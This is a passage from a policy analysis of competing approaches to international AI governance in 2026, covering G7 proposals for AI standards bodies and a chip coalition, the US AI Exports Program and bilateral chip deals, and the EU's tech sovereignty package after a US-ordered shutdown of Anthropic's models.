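According to Hemmadi (2026), in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*, Lehane also reported that Carney compared Altman's forum with the Financial Stability Board. The comparison fits the forum much better than Amodei's coalition, because the board has no authority over who may trade with whom and includes China as a member.

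Carney had made a different comparison with the 2008 crisis three days earlier. Speaking in Ireland on 14 June, he said that the loss of Anthropic's models showed the danger of "over-reliance on certain models", according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He blamed nobody for the shutdown, but said countries would be at fault if they did not learn from it and diversify. His government had already launched a national AI strategy that includes a supercomputer and computing capacity under Canadian control. Canada can let Washington lead on standards while making sure it can manage without US models, but this effort to diversify suggests that Carney's support for American leadership, if CNBC's sources are right, has limits.

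### The reasoning behind both ideas

Both proposals are based on the premise that dangerous abilities spread. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that today's hacking abilities and much more serious biological and nuclear ones could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. A British hospital's security would then depend on what developers in California and Hangzhou release. If such abilities stayed with the companies that first built them, each government could regulate its own developers and would have little need for a forum or a coalition. The 18 months is one executive's forecast, but the premise would still hold if the spread took three years.

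Both proposals also assume that separate rules weaken one another. Amodei writes that compatible standards would lighten the burden on companies and help regulators learn from each other how to measure risks. Compatible standards also matter for safety, because a developer that cannot release a model in one country may release it in a more permissive one, and people everywhere can then reach it over the internet. The forum relies on this assumption only for tests, while the coalition also relies on it for exports, where the case is stronger. If the Netherlands refused to sell China an older lithography machine and Japan sold it a similar one, the Dutch company would lose the sale and China would still get a machine.

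The argument for a coalition, unlike the argument for a common forum, depends on the premise that no democracy controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States designs the chips but relies on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese factories, so it cannot reliably keep advanced chips from China without help. Its allies cannot easily build frontier models without American chips, so both sides have something to trade. This is a good argument for a coalition but a poor one for basing it on the G7, since Taiwan and South Korea are not members, although South Korea attended the Evian summit as a guest. A testing forum could work without any of the chipmaking countries, as long as developers let it examine their models.

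The coalition also depends on other countries wanting access enough to accept safeguards. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Governments that agreed to test models and protect their weights would get chips and advanced AI in return. The value of that offer depends on what they could get elsewhere, and the coalition has much less to bargain with if free models are nearly as good as restricted ones. So as dangerous abilities spread, common safeguards become more urgent, but it becomes harder for the coalition to persuade countries to adopt them.

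Lehane used a version of the same incentive to promote the forum, telling reporters that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. But the forum does not depend on this incentive, because members could still learn which models are dangerous even if taking part earned them no access.

### The companies' interests

All three executives would benefit from common rules. Nusca (2026), in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*, points out that two of their companies were preparing to go public and that all three wanted stability while they sold AI to G7 governments. Arthur Mensch of Mistral voiced a more specific worry, telling POLITICO that the way to become "unassailable" in other countries is to own the standards and enforce them. He summarised the American pitch as "Trust us".

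Mensch's worry applies directly to Hassabis's plan. The standards body would at first write its tests in consultation with the frontier developers, and industry would probably provide most of the money. An American company could then learn what scores well on the tests before a European rival did. The plan does include some protections. Models below the frontier would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups. According to Axios, independent experts would hold a majority on the board. The body would also eventually write secret tests of its own. But if Mistral built a frontier model, it would not be exempt and would need an American body's approval to sell in the American market.

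Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the executives' proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. It cites the precedent of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore its standards. Brookings also wants standards on competition, such as fair access to computing power for companies that build applications. The large developers would probably like those standards less. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings.

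Critics of the proposals have interests too. Mistral markets itself partly as an alternative to American suppliers. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere told the leaders that democracies should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, and Cohere would presumably like to produce the second. Anthropic's motives are mixed. In 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony for the company. That policy meant turning away customers, but keeping chips from Chinese developers would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

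A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Mensch is right to ask who would write the tests. The Brookings conditions are a reasonable answer for a forum, but they help less with the coalition, where governments would also decide which companies' customers get served.

### American leadership after the June letter

Amodei asked the G7 to follow Washington's lead five days after the US government forced his company to take its best models offline. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, Macron thought it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said the response had shown how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be if someone cut off their access.

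Supporters of American leadership can answer that the June letter shows why common standards are necessary. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Commerce had no established procedure for judging how serious the reported flaw in Anthropic's safeguards was, or for deciding when the models could return. With an agreed test, officials might have asked Anthropic to fix the flaw without cutting off most customers. The United States is also the obvious place to start, because most of the developers that need testing are there.

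This answer is convincing about tests but not about access. Passing Hassabis's assessment would allow a developer to deploy a model in the United States, but nothing in his essay would require Commerce to let the same model go abroad. Amodei's coalition would leave each nation "retaining full authority over its own affairs". That may reassure Brussels about the AI Act, but it would also leave Lutnick free to send another letter. Amodei promises members free trade in chips and equipment and a share in AI's benefits, but he does not guarantee that they could keep using a particular model.

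An ally that joined on those terms would take on duties at once, such as refusing to sell equipment to China, in return for access that Washington could still withdraw. It would reasonably want the United States to bind itself first. The forum avoids most of this problem because members would keep the test results and any expertise they had gained, even if Commerce cut off a model again.

### Excluding China

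On the day of the Evian lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join, according to Stan (2026) in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China is building up the proposed body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. China also offers cheap or free models.

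Governments outside the G7 can easily see that the leaders at Evian were discussing which "trusted partners" might use American models, while China was inviting everyone. Open weights would also have spared Anthropic's customers the June shutdown. But they do not guarantee a supply of newer models, because a Chinese developer can stop publishing its weights, and China has restricted exports before, including gallium.

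Some Chinese engineers also see open models as a matter of fairness. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI "supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way" and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do it. He was not speaking for the Chinese government, but his view would appeal to many people in countries that do not expect to be on a list of trusted partners. What Liu wants is more or less what Hassabis fears, because criminals could also use a cheap open model with Mythos's abilities.

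Some US companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it good, fast and cheap.

Airbnb's choice suggests that a good, cheap model can win customers wherever it comes from. It does not show that exclusion drives customers to China, because Airbnb could buy from any American developer. A company in Brazil or Kenya has the same reasons to choose a good, cheap model, and unlike Airbnb, it also fears losing access to American ones. A coalition that offered only restricted, remotely hosted models would probably lose many of these customers.

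Amodei's supporters could reply that structured access only has to cover the few models with the most dangerous abilities. Members could publish weaker models openly and compete with China on price. That would answer the commercial part of the objection fairly well, until the open models became dangerous too.

Whether exclusion is worthwhile also depends on how long it delays China. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it, and Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that export controls have slowed China but argues that China will still get very powerful AI, only later. Amodei could accept that and still want the controls. He told the leaders that AI would be better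 than people at everything within one or two years, according to Sky News, and if he is right, even a short delay would cover the period that matters most. If progress takes decades, the same delay matters much less, and the resentment it causes may outlast the advantage.

Another objection is that a coalition cannot manage AI's dangers without China, even if it stays ahead. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance must extend beyond one alliance. It proposes a UN process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* holds that neither the United States nor China can fully deal with AI's risks alone. Hassabis's plan faces the same difficulty. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis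 Hassabis issues call to action* observes that it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body.

A UN body would also have trouble, because China and the United States would both have to let it inspect their most valuable models, and neither has shown much sign of agreeing. Amodei's coalition could at least begin with countries that already cooperate.

Governments can keep chips from China and still talk to it. Washington and Beijing have been preparing a dialogue on AI safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, though neither has a settled system for coordinating the agencies involved. But the two aims can conflict, as they did in September. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and asking Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's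 AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing dismissed the proposal in those terms. Altman's forum could invite China to discuss tests without first settling the dispute over chips, if its democratic members agreed.

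## The case for American exports and bilateral deals without common rules

Like Amodei, the Trump administration wants American AI to stay ahead of China's, but it doubts that democracies need common rules to achieve this. Its officials argue that the United States already makes the best AI and that allies will gain most by adopting it quickly. They expect regulation to slow adoption, and they would rather negotiate with one country at a time than in a global body.

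### From Paris to New Delhi

Vice President J. D. Vance made this case at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the costs of the EU's privacy and online-content laws and warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments. He also told his audience to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from smaller competitors. The same suspicion would apply to what Altman, Amodei and Hassabis proposed at Evian 16 months later.

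The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed, including Canada, France, Japan and China. The United Kingdom also declined, but for nearly the opposite reason. It thought the text did too little about national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI*.

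The White House turned Vance's themes into policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It proposed to export the whole range of American AI, from chips to applications and standards, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It reasoned that countries that could not buy from the United States would buy from its rivals. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Commerce and State departments would work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies. The White House also complained that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct.

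The administration wants common rules with allies only on exports to China, not on how companies develop AI. It urged allies to adopt American export controls on China. For allies that sold China what American companies could not, it proposed tariffs or a wider use of American rules on foreign-made goods.

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on AI exports, in the same month. CyberScoop quotes the order's aim of ensuring "that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Under this approach, common standards would spread through sales. An Italian hospital that bought an American package would get American security practices with it, and the Italian government would not have to negotiate a treaty. But the hospital would still have to obey EU law, so sales cannot replace agreement where American practice and European law conflict.

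In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States also endorsed the summit's declaration, which was consistent with that position because the declaration is not binding and gives no international body authority over American companies. In the same week India joined Pax Silica and signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States, according to Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*.

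### How the American AI Exports Program works

Trump's order gave Commerce 90 days to create an export programme, and the department launched it on 21 October 2025, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Commerce invites American companies to form consortia, selects some of their proposals and promotes them to foreign buyers, but does not sell anything itself.

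*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium. A standing consortium, which Commerce calls "pre-set", offers a complete package and does not need a buyer in mind. An on-demand consortium forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal requires.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed terms for standing consortia. Each package must cover five layers, and Commerce sets conditions on who may supply them. A "country of concern" is a country Congress has listed as a security risk, such as China.

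| Layer | What it includes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services | At least 51% American content by value, with exceptions |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No supplier controlled from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions |
| Security | Protection for the models and systems | No supplier controlled from a country of concern |
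| Applications | Software for health care, finance, government and other uses | No supplier controlled from a country of concern |

The hardware condition could be hard to meet because Taiwan makes most AI chips. Commerce may still accept a package that falls short of 51%.

The consortium's lead company, or "anchor member", must be American and have no foreign parent. It submits the proposal, names at least one target market and identifies the foreign competition there. The Commerce Department allows itself 14 business days to check that the proposal is complete and aims to decide within another 60 days. The Secretary of Commerce consults the secretaries of State, War and Energy and the director of the White House science office, then decides whether the package serves the national interest. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages. The case is generally stronger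 if American support could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology.

American officials then offer the approved packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". They can introduce a consortium to the right people, review its export licence applications sooner and refer it to federal lenders. Commerce does not guarantee any of this help. A consortium still needs all the usual export licences, and faster review does not make approval certain.

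Foreign companies can join a consortium, but normally an American company must be the largest hardware supplier and American owners must control the model. Commerce can make an exception for a foreign "National Champion", but only in a package for that company's home country. Mistral's closed models could therefore be the core of a package for France but not for Germany. The terms for open-weight models are looser. An American company could build a German package around Mistral's open models if it handled deployment, security and support. It could not build one around Alibaba's Qwen, because Commerce excludes open models from countries of concern. Allied developers can therefore take part in the programme, but outside their home markets they would mostly be suppliers to an American company.

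### What Commerce had selected by December 2026

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes him calling the contest with China "a race America has to win".

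Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the administration was calling AI "Super Intelligence", and the programme had become the American SI Exports Program. Commerce's timetable had implied an announcement about two months earlier for the last applications. Officials had warned in July that they were short of staff.

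One of the 33 packages comes from Salesforce, an American business software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the package combines the company's cloud service, its platform for AI agents, and models from Salesforce and others. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Some of its customers would presumably buy these products without federal help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned about this problem in June in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, and want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway.

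Applications for on-demand deals opened on 30 November. Commerce does not appear to have announced a foreign buyer for any of the 33 standing packages by early December, but three weeks is too soon to expect one.

### Deals with single countries

Direct deals between governments have produced firmer commitments than the exports programme. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

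The administration's chip deal with Qatar compares well with the New Delhi declaration because Qatar knows how many chips it may buy, by when and on what conditions, details that the declaration did not give the governments that endorsed it. Two governments can also trade things that have little to do with AI. The chip deal follows a May 2025 economic agreement that included Qatari investment in the United States.

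However, a country with less to invest might get worse terms, and it would have no right to the terms Qatar got. Separate deals with the United States also do not settle anything between its partners. The United Kingdom signed a technology deal with the United States in 2025, but a British company selling AI in France still has to handle the differences between British and EU law.

### The AI Opportunity Partnership statement

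The administration did seek a common position on regulation. It launched the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Thirty-five countries, including India, signed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who convened the summit, said "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

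In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and support policies that advance innovation and promote investment. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore ways to export AI technology together.

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording is milder. The signatories do not promise to repeal or avoid any law, and they set up no way to check one another's policies. A government could sign the statement and keep a strict AI law if it believed the law made customers and investors more confident.

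The earlier agreement with India was apparently firmer. According to Helberg, the two governments pledged in February to "adopt and mainstream" regulatory regimes that advance innovation. In June the signatories said only that they "support the adoption" of such policies. The weaker wording fits the administration's view that negotiating with one country at a time achieves more.

The United States and at least one other G7 member, Italy, signed the statement on regulation. Ambassador Francesco Varricchio, a special envoy of the foreign minister, signed for Italy, according to Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit*. Japan appears to have signed too, since its foreign ministry published the text. Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU belong to Pax Silica, but membership does not show that they signed the statement, because the group has a separate founding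 declaration. The EU joined the group while it was putting the AI Act into effect, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

Helberg also argued at the summit against "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country should control its own technology, because he thinks it leads countries to duplicate each other's spending. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that he prefers "innovation sovereignty" and fears that the alternative is "synchronized mediocrity". He is right that it would be wasteful for each G7 member to train its own frontier model if American models were always available. But after the June shutdown, a government might reasonably pay for a second supplier.

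Differences among allies give little support to the claim that regulation holds them back. Japan and the United Kingdom have no law as broad as the AI Act, yet neither has much AI computing power, and the UK produced no more notable models in 2025 than France did. Regulation may still discourage some investment, but slow electricity connections and a shortage of capital affect countries with strict and light rules alike.

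### Dependable supply and case-by-case limits

In April, Kratsios described the exports programme as a way of sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). About ten weeks later, Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. Foreign customers still could not use either model when Helberg opened his summit. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) covers both the summit and the restrictions.

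The administration answers that security requires some limits. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" and to stop others from using sensitive technology to threaten American national security.

Selling chips and checking who uses them can support each other. The Commerce Department might not have agreed to let Qatar buy 300,000 chips if it could not check who used them. If officials could only approve sales without conditions or refuse them, they would probably refuse more.

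But the controls do not treat all partners alike. On 15 November, the day before Commerce named the 33 consortia, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which limits what Chinese companies can rent abroad. The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil or Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica. The Bureau considers it unusually likely that buyers in these five countries will pass the chips on to others.

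Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement in these five countries if they meet reporting requirements. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. The Bureau can argue that American companies are easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

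No G7 member is on the list, although the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other officials. The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, under which allies would at least have known their status. The Biden rule would have put all the G7 members in a group of 18 favoured partners and left out several EU countries, such as Poland.

Security is a good reason to have controls, but it does not explain why allies should get no warning of them. The November rule names the countries and the conditions, and companies have 60 days to comment. An Italian ministry could plan around a similar published rule on sensitive models, but it had no way to plan around Lutnick's private letter to Anthropic. The exports programme does not solve this problem, because even a package the Secretary has selected can fail to get a licence.

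### What would show that the approach works

The number of packages Commerce approves is a poor measure of success, because Commerce controls that number. Signed contracts would be better evidence, especially contracts with buyers who had a serious Chinese or European offer. Such contracts would also help answer Winter-Levy and Tawil's objection. On-demand deals should be easier to judge than standing packages, because each consortium forms for a specific opportunity.

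Continued purchases by allies would also support the administration's case, but a government that distrusts Washington may still buy American models because it has few alternatives. Comparing those purchases with spending on substitutes, such as the French and Canadian plans for domestic AI, would be more informative. If allies bought more American AI while cutting back on such projects, they would probably have come to trust the supply.

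The administration is right that trade can go ahead without common rules, and allied governments have so far bought American technology. But it has not persuaded them that common rules are unnecessary. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states that signed Macron's Paris Call in November, including Japan and the United Kingdom, while Canada's list has only six. Microsoft, which leads a consortium in the American exports programme, also signed.

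Washington may also be making its offer less attractive by attaching a political condition. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that by mid-August the State Department had prepared a letter that would tell the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement to choose between the American-led coalition and Beijing's framework. This matters little to Italy or Japan, which are unlikely to join the Chinese body. A country that wants to buy from both sides might refuse to choose, and Washington would then have to decide whether to keep selling to it.

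## The case for European independence and for limited cooperation

Amodei's coalition and the American exports programme both assume that Europe will keep relying on American AI. After the June shutdown, many European politicians wanted Europe to be able to run essential AI without American permission. Some analysts doubt a broad alliance because they think the EU and the United States want different things from AI. They think the two should work together only where their interests already match.

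### European reactions to the shutdown

"Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," Henna Virkkunen said on 15 June, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She asked for cooperation on powerful models but said the U.S. cut in AI access showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports that she called for digital independence in a European Parliament debate the next day. Virkkunen later told the Financial Times that governments able to cut others off from AI models could use that power for their own ends, according to the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva. She said the Commission was negotiating with Washington to keep its access while planning to invest more in European models.

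Europe can build its own AI and still seek access to American models, just as a hospital with its own generator still buys electricity from the grid. Macron pursued both at Evian, where he pressed the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French ones.

Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier models to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, both on the nationalist right, also called for AI sovereignty. The liberals in the European Parliament did too, and wanted faster investment in research and computing capacity, according to Aziz-Rohlje's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models is yet another wake-up call* (2026).

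Attal's comparison fails in one respect. Countries keep oil reserves in case a shipment fails to arrive, but they cannot store remote access to a model. A government could store only the model's weights, which Anthropic does not hand over.

The case for independence holds even if no one in Washington is hostile. Lutnick had a security concern that officials in Brussels partly accepted, and European customers still lost both models. A better contract with Anthropic would not have helped them. The Next Web (2026) observed that the EU had to negotiate for access with the US government, which could switch the models off, rather than with the company that made them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the shutdown as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The council wants European autonomy to be "increased and open", which leaves room for foreign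 suppliers.

### Why the Commission will not trade its laws for access

Before the July talks, the Commission's spokesman said that EU legislation was not up for negotiation, ruling out changes to European technology law as a possible way to secure access from Washington. Von der Leyen had similarly told the Parliament in her State of the Union address that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations". The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* quotes her and describes the American tariff threats and diplomatic pressure over EU technology laws.

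The Commission is willing to change those laws for its own reasons, and in November 2025 it proposed loosening or dropping some of the AI Act's requirements. But it objects to trading such changes for concessions from Washington. In the case of model access it has a good practical reason, because amending an EU law and restoring it each take years, whereas the Commerce Department could withdraw access again with one letter.

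Virkkunen also doubts that the two sides will stay as far apart as the Trump administration wants. She said in September that the United States was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If so, the EU would be giving up rules that American companies will soon have to follow at home. But the administration is trying to override some of those state laws, so she may be too optimistic.

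The Commission's refusal covers only legislation. To avoid higher American tariffs, the EU has already committed to buying large volumes of American AI chips.

### The technological sovereignty package

On 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, the Commission proposed its main remedy for dependence. Von der Leyen said Europe could not rely on others "for the technologies that keep our hospitals running", according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

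The package contains two proposed laws and two strategies, one on open-source software and one on digital technology in the energy system. The first law, the Chips Act 2.0, would support advanced chip design and manufacturing and limit permitting to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The package's headline spending figures are mostly targets for investment the Commission hopes to attract, as Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out.

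The second law is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission's explanation of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), reports that EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies now have more than 70% of the market. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to support research on frontier AI. It also wants to change how public bodies buy cloud services, using four levels of protection. *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (Markeviciute) sets out what each level would require.

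| Level | Can a non-EU company control the provider? | Intended protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Basic |
| 2 | Yes, if its operations, equipment, staff and support for the service are all in the EU | Substantial |
| 3 | No, unless the Commission grants an exception | High, including national security |
| 4 | No | Maximum, for critical uses |

Within a year, each national government would have to work out which public services depend on the cloud and which level each one needs. It would repeat the exercise every two years.

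Only levels 3 and 4 deal with the problem Europeans saw in June. An American company could reach level 2 by running everything from Frankfurt with local staff, but its parent would still have to obey an order from Washington. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, puts about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1. They conclude that the law would probably preserve the status quo.

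American cloud companies have the opposite complaint. Their lobby group CCIA calls the law discriminatory and warns that it could fragment the European market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Both criticisms could be right, since the law would shut foreign companies out of the most sensitive work and change little elsewhere. That is a sensible division if governments sort their services well, giving the software that balances an electricity grid more protection than a town library's booking system, which can tolerate a week of disruption.

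The exception at level 3 would let the Commission recognise certain "associated third countries", so providers from other G7 countries, such as Canada or Japan, might qualify. Irion and Warso worry that the Commission would face geopolitical pressure over these decisions, and Washington would be an obvious source.

Even level 4 would not have kept Fable 5 running. The levels apply to cloud services, and a European cloud company can guarantee access to a model only if it holds the weights. The assessment also leaves out hardware, so a provider could reach the top level with data centres that run on Nvidia chips.

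The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is still some way from taking effect. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the evidence behind proposals, gave the draft a negative second opinion before allowing it to proceed. In its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the board asked for a clearer account of what it would cost customers to move to new providers. The Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal, and both the Parliament and the national governments have to approve it.

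According to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, many of the package's provisions will probably not apply until after Trump leaves office. The package is therefore a poor defence against another letter from Lutnick and makes more sense as protection against later presidents' decisions.

### Self-sufficiency and a fallback

"Sovereignty" can mean that Europe makes everything itself, which would require it to design and manufacture its own AI chips, build far more data centres and train frontier models. AI Frontiers notes that Meta will invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and that Meta's models still fall short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States is not self-sufficient by this standard either.

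A fallback is much less ambitious. A government would decide which services must not stop, store the weights of a suitable model and reserve enough computing power under European control to run it. Suppose a hospital uses Fable 5 to summarise patients' records. If Anthropic had to cut off access, the hospital's software would send the records to the stored model instead. The summaries might be worse, but doctors would still get them. The hospital would need to test the substitute beforehand, because instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another.

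The fallback could run on American chips already in Europe, but a long embargo would gradually degrade it as chips failed and models became outdated. It would still give a government time to negotiate or find another supplier. It would have lasted more than long enough in June, when the controls were in place for 18 days.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, which helps Europe because it is short of AI chips. The Parliament's researchers note that organisations can run small language models on ordinary computers and large ones on powerful servers.

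### How far behind Europe's models are

Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, publishes the weights of some of its models, so a European ministry could run them without needing anyone's permission. But only one European model was among the top 64 in the Straits Times' count, and the EU has no model close to Mythos.

The gap is smaller if Europeans are willing to use open-weight models from anywhere. AI Frontiers estimated in June that these were only months behind the best American models, and argued that most work in the European economy did not need Fable 5. A business that lost its American model could switch to an open-weight one about as good as what it had been using some months earlier, a setback most businesses could tolerate.

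However, many of the most popular open models are Chinese, so the French government would have to check a copy of one for hidden flaws before relying on it. A Mistral model would raise fewer worries about the supplier but would probably be weaker.

Cyber defence is the hardest case for doing without the newest models. A hospital can use last year's models to write summaries, but it may have to defend itself against attackers who use newer ones. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla has argued that "Europe is better off without these models" because they carry serious security risks. AI Frontiers replies that defenders need them to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Salla's argument is weaker because keeping Mythos out of Europe would not stop people elsewhere from using it to attack Europe.

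Some evidence suggests that the gap in hacking ability is narrower than the June letter implied. Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration behind the shutdown, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but that result covers only one technique. GMF also reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A European fallback could therefore cover ordinary office and medical work now but would be a poor replacement for the best security models.

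A European manufacturer's records of how its machines fail could train a very good model for predicting breakdowns, but not a general-purpose one. ASML's machines and the chip research at IMEC in Belgium give European governments something to bargain with, but they would not keep a hospital's AI running in the week after access was cut off.

AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could also gain bargaining power by hosting the American companies' computers. The companies are short of computing capacity. Anthropic tightened its limits for paying users at busy times in March 2026, and by May it had agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If Anthropic depended on data centres in Europe, it would have more reason to lobby against restrictions on European customers. But Anthropic already wanted to keep those customers in June, and it still had to comply within hours.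 Data centres would therefore help Europe more in later negotiations than when restrictions are first imposed.

### Cost, delay and divided governments

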